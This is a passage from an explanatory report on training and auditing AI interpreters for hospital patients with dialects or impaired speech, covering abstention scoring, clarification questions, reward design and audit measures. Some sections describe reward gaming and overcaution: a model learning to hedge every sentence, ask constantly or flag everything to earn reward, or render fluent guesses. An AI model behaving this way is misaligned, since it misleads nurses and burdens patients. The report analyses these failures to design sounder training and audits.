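This is above zero only if q is greater than t, so answering is worthwhile only when the model is more confident than the question requires. For t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points.

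| Chance that the answer is right | Average score in an ordinary test | Average score if t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 97% | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

An interpreter's penalty for a mistake should depend on the harm the mistake would do. With the invented figures used earlier for the blood thinner, rendering the answer without comment was the best choice only above 98.6% confidence, which means a penalty of 69 points. For small talk, the threshold was 20% and the penalty a quarter of a point. Kalai and colleagues think penalties based on real harm would be ideal but impractical, because harm depends on the application and its users. They settle for openly stated thresholds, even if these are somewhat arbitrary. A hospital that buys an interpreting app knows who will use it and for what, so it can set the thresholds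 by subject.

The scheme doesn't cover every kind of doubt. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones and gets an answer about mobile phones when he meant landlines. Nobody could spot that mistake from the question and answer alone. Interpreters face the same problem when a patient says "she took the pills home" and could mean her sister or her daughter. To train an interpreter on such sentences, a developer has to find out what the speakers meant, usually by asking them.

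### Recordings of people the software misunderstands

A recogniser trained on little slurred speech will often transcribe it with low confidence, or wrongly with high confidence, whatever the scoring rule. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* describes how a small company further trained a public recogniser on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people who had Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome, or who had had a stroke. On a hidden test set, it got 7.81% of characters wrong, against 15.26% for the competition organisers' own system.

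The speakers whom software understood worst gained most. The team grouped 124 new speakers by how many errors Whisper made with them, then tested its own recogniser on sentences that were not in the training data:

| Whisper's character errors with the speaker | Errors before further training | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 5% to 15% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 15% to 30% | 17.0% | 10.9% |
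| 30% or more | 51.9% | 30.6% |

Almost a third of characters are still wrong for people in the last group, so they need an interpreter that can ask for clarification, flag uncertainty and hand over to a human. The team also found that several changes that made no difference on average made results worse for slow or severely affected speakers, which a developer who watches only the average would not notice.

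Recordings from everyday use may be more useful for training than sentences read aloud. In *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, Huber and Kernahan (2026) adapted Whisper to one speaker with dysarthria, who recorded 92 hours of read speech and later added 8.8 hours by correcting the app's mistakes. With 22.5 hours of training data, the word error rate was 10.7% on read sentences and 16.1% on sentences like those corrected in the app. With all the data, including the corrections, the rates were 9.7% and 7.8%. The second model was also trained on more read speech, but its error rate on read sentences fell by only one percentage point, so the corrections probably explain most of the improvement in everyday use.

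Few patients could record 92 hours, so a developer needs many speakers who each contribute a little. Dialect speakers have to come from the patients' own region, since training on Swiss German barely improved recognition of Bavarian recordings. Older speakers should answer the questions that nurses ask, in their own words and at their own pace. Annotators should keep the passages they cannot understand and mark them as unclear, because an interpreter needs such examples to learn when to say it is unsure.

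Patients who agree to speak through an app have not agreed to let it train on their speech. The hospital should ask about training separately, through a human interpreter and at a calm moment, and should make clear that refusing won't affect the patient's care. Withdrawing consent is harder, because a company can delete a recording but cannot easily remove its effect on a model that thousands of people use. A personal model avoids this problem. Condado and Lobo trained and ran theirs on hardware that Condado controls, so his recordings never left his devices.

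### Examples in which the right output is a question

Developers can also train a model on dialogues in which the correct next step is to ask. Ordinary conversation is a poor source of these, because people seldom ask about ambiguous words. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined dialogues in which one person tells another how to build something from blocks. The instructions contained unclear expressions such as "the previous one", but the paper found only one case in which a builder's question came close to addressing one. Builders tended to go ahead and discover the misunderstanding later. This does little harm in a building task, but an interpreter that did the same would guess when a patient's words about medication were unclear.

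Recordings of professional interpreters would be better material, if patients and hospitals allowed their use. Developers can also create examples automatically. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) used recordings of meetings and dinner parties in which each speaker wore a microphone, while microphones across the room recorded the same words less clearly. They ran both versions through the same speech recogniser. Where only the distant version produced an error, a clear repetition would have helped, so they used those places to train a small add-on that predicts when to ask.

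When the add-on finds such a place, the system asks only about the missing words. It uses a standard question, "I didn't catch what you said between" one word and another, and asks the speaker to repeat that part. A language model may then change only the passage that the speaker repeated. The team measured the burden of these questions by counting each interruption as 1 and each repeated word as 0.05. At a burden of about 6 per minute, the questions removed 16% of word errors from the meeting transcripts when the reply came from the speaker's own microphone, and 23% when a synthetic voice gave it. A language model that corrected the transcript without asking anything removed 6%.

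Six interruptions a minute would exhaust a frail patient, but an interpreter could ask only about words that affect care. The method's most useful idea is to train the model to predict whether a repetition would help. A woman with slurred speech will probably slur the same syllable again, and a model should learn this from recordings in which patients like her say the same thing twice. If the second attempt is no clearer, the training example should show the interpreter flagging the unclear speech or handing over to a person.

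### Comparing a halting rendering with a fluent wrong one

In preference training, raters compare two outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they choose. Raters who hear only the English will probably prefer "I've been taking them since Sunday" to "The pills, since Sunday, I... since Sunday". In the research that Carpuat and colleagues review, errors that made a translation read badly reduced people's trust more than errors in meaning, although errors in meaning can be more misleading. Preference training with such raters would therefore teach the model to produce fluent English even when it is uncertain what the speaker said.

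The raters need to know the patient's dialect and hear the original recording. When nobody can make out the speech, they also need to know what the patient later confirmed she meant. Otherwise, even a native speaker may choose the fluent version because it matches their own guess.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this with speech recognition in *RAS*. They showed 42 people the correct transcript of a recording and two simulated outputs, one with recognition errors and the other with gaps in place of those errors and a few correct words. From 980 choices about which output was more reliable, they calculated that people considered a gap about half as bad as a wrong word.

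They then trained the smallest version of Whisper in two stages. First they trained it on transcripts in which a placeholder replaced each of its own errors. Then they rewarded it according to the raters' choices, with 1 point for a right word, −1 for a wrong word and about −0.5 for a gap. On recordings that mix English and Mandarin, the average score rose from −0.11 to 0.48, whereas blanking out words with low confidence scores raised it only to −0.07. Some of the improvement came from better recognition, since the share of correct words rose from 59% to 74%. On clear English audiobooks, where there was little to gain, the score rose from 0.86 to 0.88.

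The raters' penalty for a wrong word is much too low for interpreting at a bedside, though. With these rewards, a guess with a probability q of being right scores 2q − 1 on average, which is better than leaving a gap if q is above about 25%. The model would therefore learn to guess whether the woman said "not" even when its guess was more likely wrong than right. The raters had the correct transcript, so no error could mislead them, and they were judging transcripts in general. A developer of a medical interpreter should ask raters, some of whom should be clinicians and patients, to imagine a nurse acting on each output.

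### Practising in simulated conversations

In reinforcement learning, the model tries many responses and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), He, He and colleagues used the penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed as the reward, aiming to train a single model to follow whatever confidence target the user wrote in the prompt. Earlier researchers had tried to train such a model, but theirs behaved almost the same whatever the target.

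He and colleagues traced the failure partly to a routine step in training. The model answers each question several times, and the software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose half of the answers are wrong and half decline to answer. Each wrong answer then scores −1 whether its penalty was 1 point or 9, so the model can't learn that one mistake is worse than another. The team dropped the division, but very large penalties could then dominate the rest of the training. Over time, they therefore shrank both rewards and penalties for high targets, which leaves the threshold for answering unchanged.

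When the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model declined 49% of questions instead of 19%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. It had learned to be more careful on request, but its accuracy was still 9 percentage points below the 90% target. The model was not trained on targets above 90%, so the 98.6% for the blood thinner would be outside the range it was trained on. It was also trained on written questions about mathematics, science and general knowledge rather than speech.

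For an interpreter, the reward should depend on whether the listener ends up with what the speaker meant. A developer could give a simulated patient a fact, such as that she has not taken her pills since Sunday, and have her state it in a slurred recording. A second program would play the nurse, hear only the interpreter, and then report what she believes. With a penalty of 9 and an invented charge for questions, the rewards might be:

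| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The nurse believes that the patient has not taken them | 1 |
| The nurse knows that the answer is unclear | 0 |
| The nurse believes that the patient has been taking them | −9 |
| The interpreter asks the patient a question | −0.1 each |

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, used a similar set-up to test a system rather than train one. One language model played a user who knew what he wanted to say, and another, which did not know, asked him questions. Small detectors first classified why a word was doubtful. If the sound was poor, the system could ask the user to repeat the word or move to a quieter room. If the word was unfamiliar, it could ask for an explanation or a spelling. After up to three rounds of questions, the word error rate fell from 17.6% to 12.1% on noisy financial calls and from 6.1% to 4.7% for speakers with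 Indian accents.

The simulated users answered in a clear standard voice, which made the task easier. When the replies kept the speaker's accent, the error rate for Indian English fell only to 5.2%, so about a third of the gain disappeared. The loss would presumably be larger for a patient whose replies are as slurred as her first sentence. The simulated patients' replies should therefore come from real recordings of impaired speech. Some of these patients should also say yes to any suggestion, or give up after the second question.

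The developer should also balance the facts by pairing the same unclear sound with each answer equally often. If 90% of the simulated patients take their pills, the interpreter can earn a high reward by learning that patients usually do, which is the same prior that made the recogniser drop the "not". The facts also have to include the speaker's attitude. Otherwise an interpreter could turn "I suppose so, if it has to be" into "yes" and still earn the full reward, because the surgeon would correctly believe that the patient agreed.

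### Asking too often and flagging everything

If the reward for asking a question is too large, the model will ask constantly. A rater reading a transcript may think every question shows care, because she doesn't have to answer them while short of breath. In the dialogues about blocks, a language model immediately asked what "the previous one" meant, while the human builders had usually carried on. A penalty for each question discourages this, but a developer also has to check who gets asked the most. Parashar and colleagues warn that speakers with accents or speaking styles that are rare in the training data may face more interruptions. An average of one question per visit could mean none for most patients and ten for the woman with the blood thinner. A penalty that rises with each further question to the same person would protect her better than a flat one.

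If the reward depends on whether the output mentions doubt, the interpreter will learn to start every sentence with "I may have misheard", because that is the easiest way to earn it. The reward in the table above avoids this, provided that the simulated nurse ignores general warnings, as real nurses learn to do. She would still believe the wrong answer if every sentence came with a warning, and the interpreter would still lose 9 points. If it reported every answer as unclear, it would always earn 0.

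Training can also reward the content of a flag. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a small language model that earned one reward for declining questions it could not answer reliably and another for correctly explaining the problem. The model improved at both while still answering the questions it could answer. An interpreter could earn credit for a flag only if the flag identifies the doubtful word and includes the true reading among those it offers.

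A model can lose this behaviour. *Abstain-R1* covers written questions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites research in which models that learned to decline in one subject did so poorly in others, and further training weakened the ability. A developer who teaches an interpreter to ask about unclear speech and later adds a new dialect may therefore have to teach it to ask again.

### Developers' written rules

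In the 2025 editions of its *Model Spec*, a published set of rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI tells its assistant to ask politely for clarification if a user's speech is cut off or unclear during a voice conversation. OpenAI also allows the assistant to translate sensitive material that the user supplies, so a patient's crude or disturbing words are not a reason to refuse.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) uses translation to explain whom the model works for. Claude acts on behalf of the person who asked for the translation, its "principal", but should still be honest and considerate towards the other party. In a hospital, the principal would normally be the nurse or her employer, and the other party would be the patient. Professional interpreters owe both sides the same accuracy, so a developer who builds an interpreter on such a model should explicitly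 tell it to treat the patient's words with the same care as the nurse's.

A company may train a model towards general rules like these, but the rules do not show how often the model follows them. OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2025) instead contains text that developers of voice products can paste into a prompt. One sample instruction is to respond only to clear audio, and to ask for clarification if the audio is noisy, silent or unintelligible. According to the guide, replacing "inaudible" with "unintelligible" in that instruction improved the model's handling of noise. If one word can make a difference, a hospital can't assume that an instruction written in English for one model will work for another model or in another language.

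### Prompts and training

Instructions in a prompt are quick and easy to change, but they often make a model decline questions it could answer. *AnchorPrompt* (2026) compared a written instruction with a short sequence of numbers that is learned in training and placed before the input, while the rest of the model stays unchanged. Three audio models received questions about recordings that were either completely masked or buried in loud noise. With the trained sequence, they answered at most 6.7% of the masked questions and 13.4% of the noisy ones, and declined fewer than 0.3% of questions about clear recordings. The written instruction also reduced guessing in one model, but raised refusals on clear recordings to as much as 33.4%. The training included both kinds of damage, so the result doesn't show that the models would detect other kinds, such as a faint syllable in a quiet room.

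The experiment by He and colleagues gives another reason to be wary of relying on prompts. Models trained with three other methods hardly changed their behaviour when given the same confidence targets. An app may therefore behave the same whether or not its prompt sets a 90% certainty threshold for medicines.

Careful prompting can still help if the software checks the result. Fang and colleagues found that a language model with a plain instruction to correct transcripts often damages them. They then had GPT-4o look for an error first, compare how candidate words sound, and keep the original if its reasoning failed a check. Without any training, this cut wrong characters in transcripts of Chinese recordings by up to 21%. But in that best case, the share of missing characters rose from 0.13% to 0.32%. A single character often makes a Chinese sentence negative, so a correction step that improves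 the overall score could still drop the "not" from an answer about pills.

The hospital can use the prompt to specify who the speakers are, which subjects need the most certainty, and which checked sentences the app should use for its questions. But the app can only learn to notice that a syllable was too faint to make out by training on speech like the patient's.

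## How could it be audited?

A hospital can audit an interpreting app by playing recordings to it and checking the output, even though it can't see inside the app. What the hospital learns depends on what it measures, and average accuracy, the usual headline figure, leaves out most of what matters to the woman with the blood thinner.

### What an average hides

If a patient says "there is some extra bleeding" and the software writes "there isn't some extra bleeding", its word error rate is one in five. Changing "extra" to "more" would give the same rate. The example comes from *WER is Unaware* (2025), in which Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues had two clinicians compare 298 patient remarks with speech recognisers' transcripts and judge whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate hardly separated the dangerous errors from the harmless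 ones. Scores that compare meaning did somewhat better, but none was reliable.

An average across speakers can also hide poor results for some of them. Suppose an app gets 95% of answers right for nine patients in ten and 50% for the tenth, whose speech is slurred. Its average is 90.5%, so it ranks above an app that gets 90% right for everybody. Choices made before scoring can change the ranking too, as Mei and colleagues found when they removed fillers from aphasic speech.

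Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the app signalled its doubt. The score Huang and colleagues used to train Whisper does, but it weights all words equally, so a gap where the patient said "um" counts the same as a gap where she said "not".

### Recordings with known answers

The auditor first needs recordings for which she knows what the speaker meant. She can show each volunteer a picture card, such as one of a pill box that nobody has opened since Sunday, and have a nurse ask about it, with the volunteer answering in their own words. The volunteers should include people with the dialects and speech impairments that the hospital's patients have, and people with both. Half the cards should show that the patient has taken the pills and half that she hasn't.

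Several listeners who know the dialect then write down what they hear, without seeing the cards. If they all get it right, the recording is a clear control and the app has no reason to show doubt. If they disagree or can't tell, the recording is unclear and the app should show doubt. The auditor can also muffle the decisive syllable in a clear recording to get a pair that differs only in that syllable. She needs naturally unclear speech as well, because muffling is not the same as slurring. A few recordings should contain only a sigh or a cough, for which the app should produce no words.

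The auditor plays every recording to the app on the ward's own device, with the ward's usual noise. If the app asks a question, she plays a reply that the same speaker recorded earlier. She counts handovers to a human separately.

The recordings have to stay private, because a company that trained on them would get a misleadingly good result. NIST, the US standards institute, is building an evaluation programme that could help. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, organisations can submit test data that nobody else can access and receive measurements of how leading models perform on it. NIST's *AITE FAQ* gives summer 2026 as the start of testing. A hospital would still need its volunteers' permission to send their recordings to NIST.

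### Two systems and 200 recordings

Each rendering has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the app's first-ranked reading was right and whether the app signalled doubt. A flag or a question counts as a signal only if it points to the doubtful word, so a general warning that translations may contain errors does not count.

In this invented example, two systems hear the same 200 recordings, 100 clear and 100 unclear.

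| Outcome | System A, clear | System A, unclear | System B, clear | System B, unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and silent | 97 | 71 | 91 | 41 |
| Right but flagged | 1 | 3 | 5 | 23 |
| Wrong but flagged | 0 | 4 | 1 | 31 |
| Wrong and silent | 2 | 22 | 3 | 5 |

System A gives the nurse 24 wrong answers without warning, and system B gives her eight. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would still choose A, because it gets 172 of the 200 right and B gets 160.

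The auditor should also grade the silent errors by severity. *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for scoring speech recognition, uses a three-level scale that would suit an interpreter quite well. At the lowest level, only the wording differs. At the middle level, the listener understands something different but the outcome stays the same, and at the highest level, the outcome changes. Suppose ten of A's silent errors and three of B's reach the highest level.

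| Measure | How to calculate it | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all | 86% | 80% |
| Silent error rate | wrong and silent ÷ all | 12% | 4% |
| Serious silent error rate | serious, wrong and silent ÷ all | 5% | 1.5% |
| Needless flags or questions | right but flagged, clear recordings only ÷ clear recordings | 1% | 5% |
| Coverage | delivered without a flag ÷ all | 96% | 70% |
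| Error rate among unflagged renderings | wrong and silent ÷ delivered without a flag | 12.5% | 5.7% |

An audit would count needless flags, because otherwise an app could reach a silent error rate of zero by flagging everything. It would count them only on clear recordings. When even people who know the dialect can't tell what the patient said, the app is right to flag the speech, although its first guess may happen to be correct.

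Flagging more renderings should leave fewer errors among the rest, so the last two rows change together. To see whether B is better or just more cautious, the auditor can raise A's confidence threshold until A also delivers only 140 unflagged renderings. If A's confidence scores are any good, most of its 28 errors will now carry a flag. If the scores are worthless, about 20 errors will remain among the 140, compared with eight for B. Repeating this at every threshold gives a risk–coverage curve. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on scientific questions, also reports the error rate at fixed coverage levels of 80% and 90%, which is easier to put in a contract. The comparison requires the confidence scores, so a buyer should ask for them before signing.

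A test on 200 recordings can expose a bad system, but it is too small to show that serious silent errors are very rare. If an app makes no such errors in 200 independent recordings, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 recordings with no such errors. Five recordings from each of 40 people also give the auditor more information than 20 from each of ten, since an app that fails on one of a person's recordings is more likely to fail on their others.

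B's advantage also depends on whether the nurse acts on the flags. With the invented penalties used earlier for the blood thinner (100 for an unnoticed error, 30 for a flagged one and 1 for each flag), A's total penalty is 2,528 and B's is 1,820. If the nurse ignores half of all flags, the average penalty for a flagged error rises to 65, and A does better, with 2,668 against B's 2,940. The auditor therefore has to find out what listeners do with the output.

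### Equal thresholds, unequal service

The auditor should calculate these measures separately for each group of speakers. Looking only at errors can hide a large gap between groups, as a test on written text shows. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, gave three commercial systems short requests to a voice assistant in 51 languages and asked them to pick the user's purpose from a list. Answers to which the system gave a probability of at least 0.9 went through automatically, and the rest went to a person.

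For the request "hey siri what's the time", OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose the right purpose in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English speaker would have got an immediate answer. Across 1,000 requests, it let through 59% in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Among the answers that each of the three systems let through, the error rate was at most 8.2% in every language. An auditor who checked only the error rate would miss that nearly three-quarters of the Javanese requests waited for a human.

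Giving each language its own threshold did not solve this. With thresholds set to allow 5% errors in every language, coverage in English was 17 to 19 percentage points higher than the average for the other languages. An interpreter that flags doubt could have the same problem. B's overall coverage of 70% might be 90% for patients with standard accents and 50% for those with a dialect and slurred speech, who would then be asked far more questions.

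*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) warns against interpreting an error rate based on fewer than 50 accepted answers. If an app delivers only 30 unflagged renderings for patients with severe dysarthria, the auditor should report that number and record more patients before calculating a percentage.

### Asking the listener what she understood

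Ouvia is a framework that tests a translation by what the listener learns from it. Attanasio and colleagues used it to find that only about half of translated requests were usable. An English speaker reads out a request of 40 to 60 words that contains key facts, such as symptoms, how long they have lasted and the names of medicines. A Portuguese speaker who has only the machine translation then answers up to ten open questions about the content. A third person, who knows both languages, marks the answers and gives the translation an overall score from 0 to 100. The English speaker rates their satisfaction with the translation, their trust in it and their willingness to rely on it, both before and after seeing the marks.

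The share of correct answers to the questions predicted the speaker's final rating better than any other measure the team tried. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.63, against 0.56 for the overall score and 0.49 for the best automatic measure. Among the best third of translations, it still predicted the ratings, but the overall score hardly did. Questions can catch a missing medicine name in a translation that otherwise reads well.

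About 66% of ratings by white Americans were at least 4 out of 5, compared with 49% for Black Americans and 43% for Hindi speakers. After allowing for the choice of system and the topic, the bilingual checkers scored translations of white Americans' speech about 14 points higher than translations of Hindi speakers' speech. But the speakers' own ratings no longer differed significantly between the language groups as a whole, so part of the raw gap in ratings may have other causes.

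Attanasio and colleagues suggest a practical benchmark. Translations that speakers rated at least 4 had about 91% of their questions answered correctly. That may be good enough for a taxi booking, but in a message with ten medical facts it means losing nearly one fact on average. A hospital should therefore use the questions but set its own standard, and require that some of them are always answered correctly.

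The test conditions were also easier than those on a ward. The speakers recorded in quiet surroundings, and the team had used a language model to remove hesitations from the medical passages taken from recorded interviews. All the participants were playing roles, and the study covered only English into Portuguese. An audit for patients would have to reverse the roles, with the patient speaking and someone in the nurse's position answering the questions.

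Ouvia already lets the listener mark a question as unanswerable, and an audit of interpreters could make greater use of that option. If the recording is unclear, the right answer is "I can't tell whether she has taken them." A confident wrong answer counts as a silent error, even if the app displayed a flag that the listener overlooked.

### Back-translation

A hospital with no Burmese speaker may turn to back-translation, which doesn't need one. This works well for ranking whole systems. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) compared six versions of open models and found a correlation of 0.94 between their back-translation scores and the ratings people gave them on a public comparison site. The comparison covered seven widely spoken languages, including Spanish and Chinese.

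Back-translation is much weaker for checking a single sentence. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking translated manuals, cites an early study in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" was translated back perfectly. *M-GATE* (2026) describes the same long-standing objection. Two errors can cancel out, and a good translation can come back garbled. In low-resource languages, the program that translates back is often as poor as the one being tested, so the auditor can't tell which one failed. Skorobogat and colleagues found that open models scored above 88 out of 100 on widely spoken languages and below 50 on low-resource ones. Any text that scores below 80 should go to a human.

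A more basic problem with speech is that the check compares the back-translation with the transcript and never uses the recording, so it misses recognition errors. If the recogniser drops the woman's "not", the app translates "I've been taking them since Sunday" and the back-translation matches the transcript exactly.

Back-translation is more useful for deciding which passages a scarce expert should check. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Reviewers who read only the fifth of the passages that looked worst after back-translation caught 67.1% of the major errors. They still missed a third, even though the set contained an unusually large number of risky passages, which made the task easier.

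*AskQE* (2025) compares answers as the question tables in the study by Ki and colleagues do, but then accepts or rejects the translation without a human. Its decisions on medical translations matched those based on experts' markings 75.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for a plain back-translation score. It had trouble with changes in intensity, so it might miss a change from "severe pain" to "pain". It also starts from a correct original, which an auditor of live speech has only if she created the recordings herself.

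### AI judges and human raters

Ellis and colleagues also trained an AI judge, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, to grade recognition errors by clinical impact. On 50 test cases, it agreed with the final labels 90% of the time. The two clinicians who produced those labels through discussion agreed with them 94% and 80% of the time. That is a good result, but the judge worked on English text and was given the correct transcript.

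An AI judge for Dinka or a rural dialect would have neither advantage. It would have to understand the recording at least as well as the interpreter it was judging. If both rely on similar training data, they may well mishear the same syllable, and the judge would then approve the error. Lu and colleagues cite research in which AI judges' scores changed with the wording of the instructions or from one run to the next. Their own scorer, a small program, always gives the same pair of transcripts the same score, though it too needs a correct transcript to compare with.

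Human raters also disagree. In the study by Ellis and colleagues, the two clinicians gave the same label to 79% of the errors before they discussed their differences. Most of their disagreements were over whether an error had no effect or a minimal one. For some languages a hospital will find only one qualified rater, so it can't measure how reliable she is, and her mistakes become the standard. Similarly, one Amharic interpreter or translator could have shifted the human error rate in the test by Feinberg and colleagues. In a small community, the rater may also know the patient.

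The picture cards reduce this dependence. Dialect speakers have to help make the recordings, but after that anyone who reads English can see that the card shows an unopened pill box and that the app's output was "I've been taking them". The hospital can test a second app, or next year's version of the first, without finding the dialect speakers again. To check the nurse's half of the conversation, the hospital can play the app's output to people who speak only the dialect and ask them questions about it, as in Ouvia.

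### A toolkit for buyers

The best-known guide for organisations that want to buy such a system is the AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit. It comes from SAFE AI, a task force from the interpreting industry, and CoSET, a coalition that promotes deaf people's interests in language technology. They announced Part A in August 2025, according to Slator's *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit*.

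MultiLingual's *SAFE AI Task Force and CoSET Release "AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit – Part A"* summarises Part A's five checklists, which cover the organisation's readiness, specific settings such as healthcare and law, the risks of each use, the supplier, and the wording of a request for bids. The last includes compulsory pilots and human backup. In Localization Today's *Inside the AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit* (2026), an interview with four people involved, Jeff Shaul of CoSET said that risk depends on the technology, the person and the setting together. For example, ordering in a restaurant becomes riskier if the customer has a peanut allergy. His colleague Molly Glass wanted suppliers to collect statistics on their error rates and share them with users.

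The toolkit leaves each organisation to decide what counts as low or high risk. A bigger problem for an audit is that Part A sets no performance measures. Those are meant to come in Part B, on technical specifications, while Part C is meant to cover legal questions. A hospital could complete all five checklists and the compulsory pilot and still choose system A from the example because more of its renderings were right. The test with 200 recordings would fit naturally into that pilot, and the request for bids could state the highest silent error rate the hospital will accept for each group of patients.

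### Checking the system in use

No test set contains everything that patients say, so checking has to continue after an AI interpreter is bought. *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026) notes that live interpreting leaves no time for a human to review or correct anything. Reviewers can only find errors afterwards, and some American suppliers already arrange this. Lexi transcribes every conversation and has clinicians and certified interpreters audit its system regularly. Jaide Health has translators sort their corrections into style, clarity and critical meaning. The suppliers run these checks themselves, and the people Haynes interviewed expect confidence in such tools to stay low until there are robust benchmarks for quality.

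Reviewers need the original audio next to the rendering. The record should also hold the nurse's question, any flag and the readings the app rejected. A human interpreter who knows the patient's language variety should listen to the patient before seeing the rendering, since reading it first can easily influence what they hear.

Reviewers will miss the app's silent errors if they check only the recordings it flags. Suppose an app interprets 10,000 utterances a week and flags 500, and 1% of the other 9,500 are wrong. Reviewers would find none of those 95 errors among the flagged recordings, but a random sample of 300 unflagged utterances should contain about three. The hospital can draw more of the sample from answers about medicines, allergies and consent, as long as it corrects for this when it estimates the overall error rate. CTRC's *Health Care AI Toolkit* (2025), from a Californian telehealth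 centre, likewise recommends checking systems more often where the risk is higher, and giving staff and patients a way to report concerns.

Patients who don't know that anything went wrong won't complain, so the hospital has to contact them, for example by having a human interpreter call a random sample of patients a day or two later. The interpreter would ask what they had told the nurse and what the nurse had told them, and compare the answers with the notes. When reviewers find a serious error, someone should correct the medical record and tell the patient in their own language. Nurses should also report contradictions, such as a full pill box belonging to a patient who, according to the app's translation, takes her pills every day. Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, counts such incident reports, along with audits and clear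 rules for calling a human, as part of a safety culture in which staff expect failures.

All this requires recording, which carries its own risks. Attanasio and colleagues warn that a voice can identify a speaker even without a name attached, and that some software can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio. Volunteers in their study agreed to the release of their recordings, and anyone who requests them has to acknowledge that they are not for cloning voices or identifying speakers, but the team concedes that it cannot enforce this. A hospital does not need to release its recordings. It can let reviewers listen on its own system and delete the audio after a fixed period. Patients must be able to refuse recording without losing the interpreter.

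People who fear the immigration authorities will also refuse to be recorded more often than others, so the audit will miss errors the AI makes when interpreting for them. With the patient's permission, a second interpreter could listen to some of these visits live and note errors without making a recording. For patients who can't understand what they would be agreeing to, the hospital may have to rely on volunteers with similar speech.

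Finally, the product changes, as Google's scores for Somali did, and a hospital can't always tell when this happens. Two of the three systems that Yao and colleagues tested returned a dated version name with every answer, but the third, gpt-6-luna, had no dated version.

The contract should require the supplier to date each version and give notice of every update, and the hospital should rerun its private recordings after each one. It should compare the results recording by recording, because the total can stay the same if six answers about medicines that used to be flagged are now wrong without a flag and six others improve. Running each recording several times will show which changes are due to chance. If the new version makes more serious errors without flagging them for any group, the hospital can keep the old version. If the supplier has already withdrawn the old version, the hospital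 should use a phone interpreter for those patients' questions about medicines until the problem is fixed.
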